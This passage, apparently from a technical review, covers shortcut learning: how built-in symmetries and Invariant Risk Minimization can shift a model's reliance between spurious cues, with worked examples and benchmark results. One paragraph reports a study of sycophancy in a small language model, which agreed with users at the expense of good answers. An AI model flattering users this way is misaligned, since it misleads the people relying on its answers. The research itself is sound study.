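With $b_1 = 0.5$, $b_2 = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$, removing the first cue raises the weight on the second from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is a real increase in reliance, unlike a loss of accidental support. A negative correlation lowers the weight instead. If $r$ were −0.4, the weight on the second cue would fall to zero, so removing the first shortcut would also end reliance on the second.

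Cues are likely to be correlated in this way when one laboratory or hospital leaves several marks on its data. A hospital's scans might share a metal token, a certain brightness and a dark border. Each mark helps a model identify the hospital, and so predict the diagnosis. If the marks nearly always occur together, $r$ is close to 1, and a model that loses one mark can recover almost all of that mark's predictive value from the others.

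Two cues can also be correlated only because both track the label. In files A, with each feature coded as +1 or −1, least-squares regression gives size a weight of 0.12. Removing orientation raises that weight to 0.28, but it raises the weight on chemistry in the same proportion, from 0.29 to 0.67. Chemistry still outweighs size by the same factor, so the yes-or-no answers depend on size no more than before. When the two cues share a source unrelated to chemistry, only size gains weight.

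For a rotation symmetry, $r$ depends on how the molecules are oriented in the training files. If every molecule were equally likely to appear in any orientation, the orientation cue would average to zero for both large and small molecules, and $r$ would be zero. But then orientation couldn't predict the label either. Orientation can be a shortcut only if some molecules are more likely to appear in certain orientations, and in that case it can also be correlated with size.

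It also matters here whether the symmetry is imposed during training or afterwards. In the example above, a model trained with the symmetry ends up with a weight of 0.5 on size, while a model averaged over rotations after training keeps the weight of 0.2. If size does not predict the answer for next year's molecules, it adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the first model's expected squared error and only 0.04 to the second's. The second model is less accurate on data like the training data, so a laboratory that chooses by ordinary test accuracy would probably pick the first.

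An invariance can also remove a core feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A misleading difference between the answers can correlate with a difference in quality and so gain some of its predictive value, which the paper calls leakage. Adding more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this. The proposed remedy is to add pairs of answers that share the same core features and differ only in misleading ones, and to label either answer the winner with equal probability.

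Penalties on large weights can also shift a model's reliance to a shortcut, even when nobody removes a feature. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analyse several of these penalties in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* The common L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and favours models that use few features. If a core feature and a shortcut always agree in the training data, the penalty is the same whichever of them carries the weight, so training may put all of it on the shortcut. Another penalty treats features that experts know to be causal differently from the rest. When the weights on these known features shrink, training can compensate by putting more weight on a shortcut.

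A penalty on squared weights, called L2, can increase the weight on a shortcut, although Hong and colleagues also state that it always shrinks it. They show shrinkage only along certain combinations of features, not for each feature's weight. Suppose the core feature equals the answer exactly and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Without a penalty, the core feature has a weight of 1 and the shortcut has a weight of 0. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, the core's weight falls to 0.725 and the shortcut's rises to 0.225. The drop in the core's weight agrees with another of their findings, that penalties meant to suppress shortcuts can also suppress causal features.

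Many developers train networks with weight decay, a penalty much like L2. A built-in symmetry can stop a network from using orientation, but the penalty may still spread the remaining weight over chemistry and size when chemistry alone would be enough.

### Tests on deep networks

Alavi tested the margin rule on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a black or white patch in one corner, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut matched the animal 95 percent of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2 percent on similar pictures and 0.0 percent on the worst combination of misleading shortcuts. A network trained with all four shortcuts randomized reached only about 73 percent, so the animals were much harder to learn than any of the shortcuts.

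Alavi trained networks with every subset of the four shortcuts covered and tested each network on all 16 combinations of helpful and misleading shortcuts. The rule predicts that accuracy will drop when a newly covered shortcut had been helpful and an uncovered one is misleading, and in those cases accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of all the statistically significant changes, 97.6 percent were in the predicted direction.

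One prediction was that covering a helpful shortcut would make no difference once a developer had covered every misleading one, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average. Most of the drop came from covering the last shortcut. The network often misidentified the animal itself, and the helpful shortcut had been correcting those mistakes.

The effect was larger with eight planted shortcuts. Alavi covered four and tested pictures in which only some of the other four were misleading. Average accuracy on these pictures fell from 89.7 to 47.3 percent.

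These drops fit a loss of accidental support, but one of the five training runs with four shortcuts also showed a real rise in reliance on the stripes. In that run, the ordinary network barely used the stripes: randomizing them changed its internal score by 0.08 on average, whereas the most disruptive of the harmless edits, such as adding noise, changed it by 0.93. After Alavi covered the other three shortcuts and retrained the network, randomizing the stripes changed the score by 2.97, and the harmless edits changed it by at most 0.26. Because the score's scale varies between networks, the comparison with harmless edits is more informative than the ratio of 2.97 to 0.08. The margin rule does not predict this rise, because each weight in the linear setting is independent of the others. The ordinary network may have fit most of the training data using the other three shortcuts before it learned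 anything about the stripes.

The results for real photographs are milder. In the bird photographs described earlier, covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on images where only the background was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 85.8 percent. Covering both cues gave 98.2 percent. Larger networks with more pretraining were less affected by the two shortcuts. Without covering, worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7 percent for the smallest network to 85.4 percent for the largest.

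Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and repeated the comparison of methods. JTT reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 8.3 to 1.2 points, but increased the loss from a misleading object from 10.1 to 16.4 points. When both were misleading, JTT reduced the loss from 61.4 to 16.5 points. Randomizing both cues kept every loss to about 2 points or less and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0 to 94.1 percent.

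None of these experiments used a built-in symmetry, and building in invariance to rotations or reflections would not have removed the cues. A fire hydrant can still be told from a cow after rotation, and a red tint from a blue one. A quarter turn changes horizontal stripes into vertical ones, but it also turns the cat, so a rotation-invariant network could still learn how the stripes lie relative to the cat. The link to built-in symmetry comes from the mathematics, which depends on which cues are covered but not on how they are covered. This argument is reasonable for linear models with plenty of data but less secure for deep networks, because a symmetric architecture also changes which of the remaining features are easy to learn.

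Researchers have reported a similar pattern in language models, but the evidence is weaker. *Beacon* (2025) tested instructions meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of good answers. Emotional framing was the most common cause of errors for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When the model was instructed to disregard emotional framing, its accuracy fell from 88.0 to 78.7 percent. Emotional framing still accounted for 69 percent of the errors, and a new kind of error made up the other 31 percent. Because the instruction failed to remove the first cue, the result provides little evidence about what happens when a cue is actually removed.

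### Invariance to something that matters

An invariance that removes part of the core feature does more damage than one that only leaves a shortcut in place, because the model loses useful information and may also rely more on shortcuts. Suppose that 6s in the training data are in blue ink and 9s in black. A network that is invariant to half turns cannot tell the two digits apart by shape, so it will probably learn to use the ink color.

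Alavi's work on faulty edits gives a way to measure this. A developer who covers a background by pasting in new ones may sometimes change the bird as well and keep the old label. If this happens in a fraction $\delta$ of the training examples, a core feature that agreed with the label 90 percent of the time now agrees only

$$0.9(1-\delta) + 0.1\,\delta = 0.9 - 0.8\,\delta$$

of the time. On files A with orientation covered, the model stays right on every combination as long as this exceeds 0.8, the figure for size. So $\delta$ must be below 12.5 percent. With size covered too, the core only has to beat chance, and $\delta$ can be anything below 50 percent. Making a model invariant to half turns when it has to tell 6s from 9s is like setting $\delta$ to exactly 50 percent, which leaves the shape with no weight at all.

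Alavi covered the background in the bird photographs, then pasted a bird of the wrong class into 5 percent of the edited pictures. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. A network with both cues covered tolerated more of these mistakes, as the formula predicts.

Networks can also become too invariant without anyone intending it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that they could change the class-specific content of almost any image in two standard datasets without changing a network's internal activations. They attribute this partly to the standard training loss, which does not push a network to use all the evidence for a label once some of it is enough.

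*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, describes a related problem with deliberate invariance. Some networks that classify handwritten digits are mathematically guaranteed not to change their answers when the pixels change slightly. Tramèr and colleagues altered images within the guaranteed limit so that human readers saw a different digit. The networks still gave their original answers, as guaranteed, but those answers were now wrong.

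### Can removing a shortcut make the worst case worse?

Supporters of building in a symmetry have a good reply to the UrbanCars evidence if the symmetry is correct. Under the margin rule, the worst combination is the one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads. Its margin is the core's salience minus the saliences of those shortcuts, so covering one of them raises the margin. In the bottom row of the table for files A, the margin rises from −2.13 with nothing covered to −0.75 with size covered and 0.81 with orientation covered. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows in this setting. Some subgroups do worse, but none falls below the old minimum.

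The experiments mostly agree. All eight of Li and colleagues' corrections for a single cue helped where both cues were misleading. In the cat and dog pictures, each of the 32 ways of covering one more shortcut raised the average margin of the worst subgroup.

A better margin does not always improve accuracy, though. Average worst-group accuracy for cats and dogs was 0.0 percent with no shortcuts covered, 0.1 percent with one, 0.7 percent with two, 6.3 percent with three and 70.9 percent with all four. The core was weaker than each shortcut, so one uncovered shortcut was usually enough to decide the answer. A symmetry that covered three of the four would have improved worst-group accuracy only slightly and lowered accuracy on many of the other combinations.

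The worst case may also be rare. In the UrbanCars training mix, pictures with one misleading cue are 38 times as common as pictures with two. Group DRO with background labels lowered accuracy on that mix from 97.8 to 96.0 percent. This trade makes sense for a developer who expects both cues to fail, but not for one who expects only the second object to fail. Testers can measure the worst case only for cues they know about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that good results on known shortcuts do not establish that a model uses meaningful features.

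Alavi's proof also depends on the features being independent given the label. In the regression example with two correlated cues, removing one raised the weight on the other to 0.5, but the total weight on the cues fell from 0.7 to 0.5. With only two cues and a core feature unrelated to either, removing one cue cannot raise the total weight on shortcuts, because $|b_2 + r\,b_1|$ is at most $|b_1| + |b_2|$.

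A symmetry can make even the worst case slightly worse if the model had been using the removed cue in place of several others. Suppose a model has three cues: orientation, size and electric charge. Orientation has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two, which are unrelated to each other. The model puts a weight of 0.5 on orientation and none on the others. If the developer removes orientation, the weights on size and charge rise to 0.3 each. When every available cue misleads by one standard deviation, the prediction is now off by 0.6, up from 0.5.

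## The view that invariance should be learned from varied environments

Most shortcuts are not symmetries. Rotating a scan does not remove a hospital's metal token from it, for example, and rotating a large molecule does not make it small. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed a way to learn invariances that the developer does not know in advance. They contrast this with architectures and data augmentation, which enforce known invariances.

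Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a network that tells cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can classify by landscape, and it then fails on cows at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on pasture in 80 percent of the cow pictures from one and 90 percent from the other. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Developers usually shuffle their data together, which destroys this information. Arjovsky and colleagues instead keep each source separate, as an *environment*, and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

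### The objective and its practical version

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a model into two parts. A function $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

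The sum is the ordinary training error. The condition requires $w$ to be the best classifier for these features in each environment taken alone. The problem has two levels because checking the condition for any choice of features means solving a smaller training problem in every environment.

Suppose the laboratory's files C came from two sources that contributed equal numbers of files. Chemistry agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in both sources, but size agrees 98 percent of the time in one and 82 percent in the other, which averages to the 90 percent in the combined files. The best weight on size is $\log\frac{0.98}{0.02} = 3.9$ in the first source and $\log\frac{0.82}{0.18} = 1.5$ in the second, so if the features include size, no single classifier is best in both. The best weight on chemistry is 1.4 in both, so chemistry meets the condition.

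The two-level problem is very hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They call this version IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, and its output is a score. The classifier is a single number $w$, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. The gradient measures how quickly the error in one environment changes when every score is scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero in every environment, rescaling the scores would not reduce the error in any of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training (ERM).

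### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a task they built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They labeled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped 25 percent of the labels at random. They also colored each image red or green, so that color matched the resulting label in 80 percent of the images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in the test set. A model that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right 75 percent of the time in every environment, while one that uses only color is right 85 percent of the time in training and 10 percent in the test.

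| Model | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ERM) | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary network, gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal invariant model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |

A simplified version with one number for color and one for shape shows what the penalty does. Let color, shape and label each be +1 or −1, let the score be $a$ times the color, and let the error be half the squared difference between score and label. If color agrees with the label a fraction $q$ of the time, the gradient is $a^2 - a(2q-1)$. The gradient is zero in both environments at $a = 0$, and otherwise only at $a = 0.6$ in one and $a = 0.8$ in the other, so no useful score based on color has a gradient of zero in both. The best compromise is $a = 0.7$, where the gradients are 0.07 and −0.07. A score of 0.5 times the shape has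 a gradient of zero in both environments.

The color model's total error over the two environments is 0.51 and the shape model's is 0.75, so ordinary training selects the color model. The penalty adds $0.0098\lambda$ to the color model's total, and the shape model has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.5.

The penalty is much weaker when the shortcut is strong and the environments are similar. If color agreed with the label in 95 percent of the images in one environment and 96 percent in the other, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 3,500. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that strong correlations between a shortcut and the label can greatly reduce IRM's performance.

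The network in the gray-images row has a built-in invariance. Swapping red and green generates a symmetry group with two elements, and a network that sees only gray images cannot respond to the swap. It scored 6 points higher than IRM on the test, but only because the researchers knew that color was the shortcut.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a larger difference on another colored version of MNIST, with two colors for each label. IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a grayscale model worked perfectly. In one setup, the two colors of each label appeared in a ratio of 60 to 40 in the first environment and 40 to 60 in the second. If the labels shared no colors, color identified the label perfectly in both environments, so IRM's condition would not have excluded color.

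The 66.9 percent also depends on information that a developer would not have. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and picked the network that did best when the test environment was included in the comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) measured how much this matters in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, using each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn as the test. When they chose settings on held-out data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8 percent and ordinary training 52.0. When they chose settings on the test environment, IRM averaged 70.2 and ordinary training 58.5. Held-out training data contain the same shortcut, so they favor settings that let the network use color.

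### How many environments IRM needs

Two environments are enough for Colored MNIST because only one cue varies. With more cues, a model can combine them so that their variations cancel. Suppose molecules that block the enzyme have a higher average size and electric charge than those that don't. In the first source, the difference is 1 unit for size and 3 for charge. In the second, it is 3 for size and 1 for charge. The sum of the two cues therefore differs by 4 units in both sources. If the spread is also the same in both, the best classifier on the sum is the same, so the sum satisfies IRM's condition. It would no longer do so if a third source were added in which both differences are 1 unit, because the sum would differ by only 2 units there.

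*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that this is the general pattern when the input is a linear mixture of normally distributed features. Let $E$ be the number of environments and $d_e$ the number of independent features whose relation to the label varies. If $E > d_e$, any useful linear solution that meets IRM's condition ignores the varying features, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments are distinct enough, some solution meets the condition, uses varying features and has a lower training error than the ideal model, so IRM will rank it higher. A laboratory with five data sources could in principle exclude up to four such features, but an image probably contains far more.

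A nonlinear model can behave almost exactly like the ideal one in training but fail elsewhere. In one construction, the varying features of each training environment cluster around that environment's average. The model uses only the core features inside these clusters and behaves like an ordinarily trained model outside them. Almost all training examples lie inside the clusters, so IRM's penalty on this model shrinks exponentially as the number of varying features grows. A new environment that differs enough from the old ones lies almost entirely outside the clusters, so the model relies on shortcuts there as much as an ordinarily trained one. If the shortcuts are also reversed in the new environment, and strong enough, the model's accuracy is close to zero.

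This proof shows that a bad solution exists with nearly the same value under IRM's objective as a good one, but not that training a network would arrive at it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the model can in effect memorize which environment is which.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem with the penalty that more environments do not solve. They studied the two-number version of Colored MNIST with a more predictive core feature. Shape agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and color disagrees with the label 20 percent of the time in one environment and 25 percent in the other.

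Let $p$ be a model's score for the label that shape indicates when color indicates the same label, and let $r$ be that score when color indicates a different label. A model that ignores color has $p = r$. The table compares ordinary training, IRM with an unrestricted classifier, and the restricted version that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows. The last column is for an environment where color disagrees with the label 90 percent of the time.

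| Method | $p$ | $r$ | Error in the two training environments | Error with color reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Restricted IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The restricted version relies on color more than ordinary training does. IRMv1 only tests whether scaling all the scores by the same factor would lower the loss. The third model is slightly too confident when the two cues agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling the scores up would raise the loss when the cues agree and lower it when they disagree, and the two effects cancel exactly.

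They cancel in every environment of this kind. If color disagrees with the label a fraction $\beta$ of the time, the gradient in the penalty is

$$p^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+r^2(0.1+0.8\beta)-p(0.9-\beta)-r(\beta-0.1).$$

For fixed $p$ and $r$ this is a straight line in $\beta$, so if it is zero for two values of $\beta$, it is zero for all values. Further environments therefore cannot rule out the third model and can only count against it by raising its average error. Kamath and colleagues calculate that the average $\beta$ would have to reach about 0.29 before the restricted version yielded the right model.

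The harm in this example is limited, because all three models rely on shape every time, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. The effect was also weaker in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these rates, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test error, although IRMv1 did worse in a variant that processed shape and color separately. On the original Colored MNIST rates, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training across random settings.

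With small samples, there may also be no useful model that is exactly invariant, because even a core feature will agree with the label slightly more often in one sample than in another. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the restricted version finds the right model and shifted the rates by half a percentage point or less. The only remaining solution gave every input a score of zero.

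### When nobody has labeled the environments

IRM also needs to know which environment each example came from. Many datasets don't record this, so several methods try to infer it. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this inference is impossible without further assumptions, because the same data can come from two processes with different core features.

Their example has two yes-or-no features. In the combined data, the first agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and the second 85 percent, independently given the label. Two accounts fit:

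- The first feature is the core feature and always agrees 75 percent of the time. The second is a shortcut that agrees 80 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other.
- The second feature is the core feature and always agrees 85 percent of the time. The first is a shortcut that agrees 80 percent of the time in one environment and 70 percent in the other.

Once the environments are pooled, the two accounts predict exactly the same proportion of every combination of features and label. If the environments are labeled, comparing their agreement rates is enough to tell which account is correct.

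Colored MNIST matches the first account, with shape as the first feature and color as the second. Lin and colleagues built a counterpart, MCOLOR, to match the second account, with color as the core feature and shape as the shortcut. They compared IRM with methods that don't use environment labels. One of these, EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), first trains an ordinary model and uses it to guess the environments, assuming that this model relies mainly on the shortcut.

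| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST (%) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL does as well as IRM when its assumption is right and fails badly when it is wrong. Color is the stronger cue in both datasets, so the ordinary model relies on it and EIIL discards it in both. The same objection applies to Just Train Twice, which also uses an early model's mistakes to identify its shortcuts.

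Partial information about the environments can be enough to learn an invariance. Lin and colleagues propose using whatever else was recorded with each example, such as the time or place of collection, to divide the data into environments where the shortcuts vary as much as possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, this finds the core features. But Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a random split produces environments that are all alike, and that a split on the wrong variable can create new misleading correlations and destroy the invariance the developer is looking for.

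### Replies from supporters of IRM

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, argue that whether IRM beats ordinary training depends on how the shortcut arises. They distinguish three cases:

- **Covariate shift:** environments differ in which inputs are common, but a given input has the same expected label everywhere.
- **Confounding:** a hidden factor affects both the cue and the label.
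- **Anti-causal cues:** the label affects the cue, as in Colored MNIST, where the researchers chose the color to match the label.

Under covariate shift, ordinary training and IRM both find the right model given enough data, and they need about the same number of examples. In the other two cases, ordinary training stays biased however much data it has, because the cue does add information about the label in the training environments. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in these cases IRM can get within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right model with a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The proof covers linear and polynomial relationships and assumes enough varied environments. For polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the required number of environments grows like $n^p$, so the result does not resolve Rosenfeld and colleagues' objection about the number of environments.

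The experiments compared IRM with ordinary training on versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. Under covariate shift, neither method was clearly better. With anti-causal colors, or a mixture of the two mechanisms, IRM made far fewer errors. With confounded colors, IRM's error rate was 45 percent, well below ordinary training's 70 percent but only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

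The distinction also shows where IRM is likely to be least useful. If the core feature alone predicts the label perfectly, a model can put some weight on a shortcut and still make no errors in any training environment. Its classifier is then the best possible one in each environment, so it satisfies IRM's condition. When a large network memorizes its training data, its training error is close to zero in every environment, and IRM's penalty is also close to zero, whatever features the network uses. Lin and colleagues cite reports that IRM is less effective in large networks, and earlier work that attributes this mainly to overfitting.

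Other researchers have tried to repair the penalty. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse the condition. IRM requires the average label for a given score to be the same in every environment, while their method, MRI, requires the average score for a given label to be the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, compares the average of score times label across environments. In Kamath and colleagues' example, that average is

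$$p(0.9-\beta)+r(\beta-0.1),$$

which has the same value for different $\beta$ only if $p = r$. The model that slipped past IRMv1's penalty has $p = 0.96$ and $r = 0.29$, so MRI-v1 excludes it.

Huh and Baidya tested the change on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. Color agrees 100 percent of the time in one training environment, 80 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test. With a better optimization method than the usual fixed penalty, the change helped the models' confidence more than their accuracy. IRMv1 reached 91 percent test accuracy and MRI-v1 reached 90 percent, but the test loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence, was 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI-v1. With the usual penalty, IRMv1's accuracy fell to 52 percent and MRI-v1's only to 86 percent, so some of IRM's poor reputation may be due to how people optimize it.

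MRI is stricter in another respect, because it requires label proportions and the distribution of the core features to be the same in every environment. A laboratory that tests mostly promising molecules therefore could not simply combine its data with those of a laboratory that tests everything. In the linear case, MRI-v1 still needs more environments than there are varying features. It also needs the environments to overlap. On two standard photo datasets without this overlap, neither MRI nor IRM did significantly better than ordinary training.

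### The record on benchmarks

The most influential comparison is DomainBed, a set of seven image-classification datasets. Each dataset has several *domains*, which serve as the environments. PACS, for example, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who assembled DomainBed, trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for nine methods, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings using data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy and IRM 66.0. No method beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point.

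More recent results are worse for IRM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares the two methods on four of the same datasets. The table lists its accuracies, in percent, beside those from 2020.

| Dataset | ERM, 2020 | IRM, 2020 | ERM, 2026 | IRM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 81.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 58.2 |
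| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 47.2 | 38.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 30.6 |

Ordinary training scored about the same both times, but IRM's average deficit on these datasets grew from about 2 points to nearly 8. IRM's results evidently depend a lot on how researchers set it up.

These datasets may not test what IRM is for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes which images appear but probably not which label an image should have. For example, a dog has the same label in a sketch as in a photograph. This is covariate shift, where Ahuja and colleagues' theory predicts no advantage for IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label tends to be stable, so ordinary training has a good chance of success. They expected IRM to help more when the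 label comes from another source, such as a biopsy whose result a model predicts from an X-ray.

Poor accuracy on sketches after training on photographs may therefore be due more to unfamiliar images than to shortcuts, and DomainBed results cannot distinguish the two causes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also applied strong data augmentation to the photographic datasets for every method, including random crops, horizontal flips and color changes. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, so it may already have removed some of the shortcuts that IRM was supposed to find.

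*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with changes that occur in actual use, such as new hospitals, cameras and users. One of them, OGB-MolPCBA, can be used to compare IRM with ordinary training on molecules. The task is to predict whether a molecule is active in each of a set of laboratory tests. The domains are *scaffolds*, the structural frameworks that molecules share, and none of the test molecules' scaffolds occur in training.

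Ordinary training reached an average precision of 27.2 percent on the new scaffolds, compared with 34.4 percent when Koh and colleagues split the molecules at random. Average precision measures how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. IRM, group DRO and CORAL (a method that matches feature statistics across domains) all did worse than ordinary training.

The models in this comparison receive each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, without coordinates, so they are exactly invariant to rotation. But their precision dropped by 7 points on new scaffolds. Rotation invariance doesn't make a model reliable on new chemistry, although the drop could come from unfamiliar structures as well as from shortcuts.

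The result is weaker evidence about IRM on molecules in general, because scaffolds make poor environments for it. The dataset has 437,929 molecules and 120,084 scaffolds, an average of fewer than four molecules per scaffold. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports that the benchmark assigns the largest scaffold groups to training. This helps somewhat, but Koh and colleagues still consider the groups too small for methods of this kind. IRMv1 has to estimate a gradient within each environment, and an estimate from a handful of molecules is mostly noise. Scaffolds also differ in chemistry, including the core feature. Environments that differed in who chose the molecules, or in how a laboratory measured them, would be more likely to reveal a shortcut such as size.

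### Size and orientation in the same files

In the laboratory's files C, rotation invariance excludes orientation but not size. IRM can exclude size, because size agrees with the label more often in one of the two sources than in the other. Suppose both sources prepared their files with the same software, and orientation therefore agrees with the label 95 percent of the time in each. IRM would then keep orientation, because its relation to the label is the same in both sources.

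The table gives the accuracy of four models, assuming IRM works exactly as intended. In next year's molecules, size and orientation are both random.

| Training | Ordinary test data (%) | Next year's molecules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.7 | 65 |
| Rotation invariance | 90 | 50 |
| IRM | 95 | 50 |
| Rotation invariance and IRM | 80 | 80 |

Either remedy alone makes the model worse on next year's molecules. The model's answers depend entirely on size under rotation invariance and entirely on orientation under IRM. Randomizing orientation alone lowers the IRM model's accuracy by 45 points, compared with 11.7 for the ordinary model. Learned invariance can thus shift reliance from one shortcut to another, as built-in invariance can. The ordinary model does better than either because its answers follow a majority of the three features, so chemistry still affects the answer when the two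 shortcuts disagree.

With both remedies, only chemistry is left. That is the best result on next year's molecules and the worst on ordinary test data.

Building in the symmetry requires knowing that orientation cannot matter, but one source of data is enough. IRM doesn't require anyone to suspect size, but the laboratory needs sources in which size relates differently to the label, and a record of each molecule's source. If every source had bought its molecules from the same catalog, a model trained with IRM would rely on size too. Editing the training examples to randomize a cue needs no second source, but it does require knowing the cue, and nobody can randomize a molecule's size without changing its chemistry.

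Mouli and Ribeiro's method, which tests a list of candidate symmetries on a single environment, can't help with size for the same reason. It can test color in Colored MNIST, where swapping red and green is an obvious candidate. But if the two training environments are combined into one, ignoring color lowers the best possible accuracy from 85 to 75 percent. This drop exceeds the limit in their rule, so the method would keep color. That decision is wrong for Colored MNIST but right for MCOLOR, even though their combined training data have the same proportions.

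## Which cues in real datasets a symmetry removes, and at what cost

In the laboratory's synthetic data, orientation agrees with the label 95 percent of the time. In real datasets, a built-in rotation symmetry has a shortcut to remove only if orientation also helps predict the label. Researchers have found that preferred orientations are very common in widely used datasets of molecules and three-dimensional shapes, but in the molecular datasets, orientation usually carries little information about the label.

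### Testing for a preferred orientation

Lawrence and colleagues applied their classifier test, which compares original examples with randomly rotated ones, to several datasets besides QM9. As before, a score of 50 percent means the examples have no preferred orientation.

The highest possible accuracy depends on the group. If each image occurs in only one of $r$ possible orientations, a random rotation leaves it unchanged $1/r$ of the time, and the highest possible accuracy is $1 - \frac{1}{2r}$. This is 87.5 percent for the four quarter turns and approaches 100 percent for all rotations in three dimensions.

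| Dataset | Score (%) | Probable source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| QM9, small organic molecules | 98.3 | Software that generated the structures |
| QM7b, small organic molecules | 89.7 | Processing that arranged molecules by similarity |
| OC20, molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3 | Every surface lies in the same plane |
| ModelNet40, shapes of objects | 93.9 | Researchers aligned the shapes |
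| MNIST, handwritten digits (quarter turns) | 86.9 | People write digits upright |

QM9's creators used CORINA, a commercial program that turns a text description of a molecule into coordinates. In *Take Note*, Lippmann, Remme and colleagues (2026) found that one bond in each QM9 molecule lies almost exactly along the y axis. They think CORINA is probably responsible, though its code is not public. They also found that chemically similar molecules tend to have similar orientations, so orientation can carry information about chemistry.

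Alignment can also vary within a dataset. OMol25 combines about 100 million molecular systems from several sources. Lippmann and colleagues found strong alignment in some subsets, but orientations in the SPICE2 subset were statistically indistinguishable from random. A model without rotation symmetry might therefore use orientation to guess which subset a molecule came from, much as the pneumonia classifier identified the hospital. In principle, this variation could also let IRM exclude orientation. IRM could not do this in the laboratory's files because both sources used the same software.

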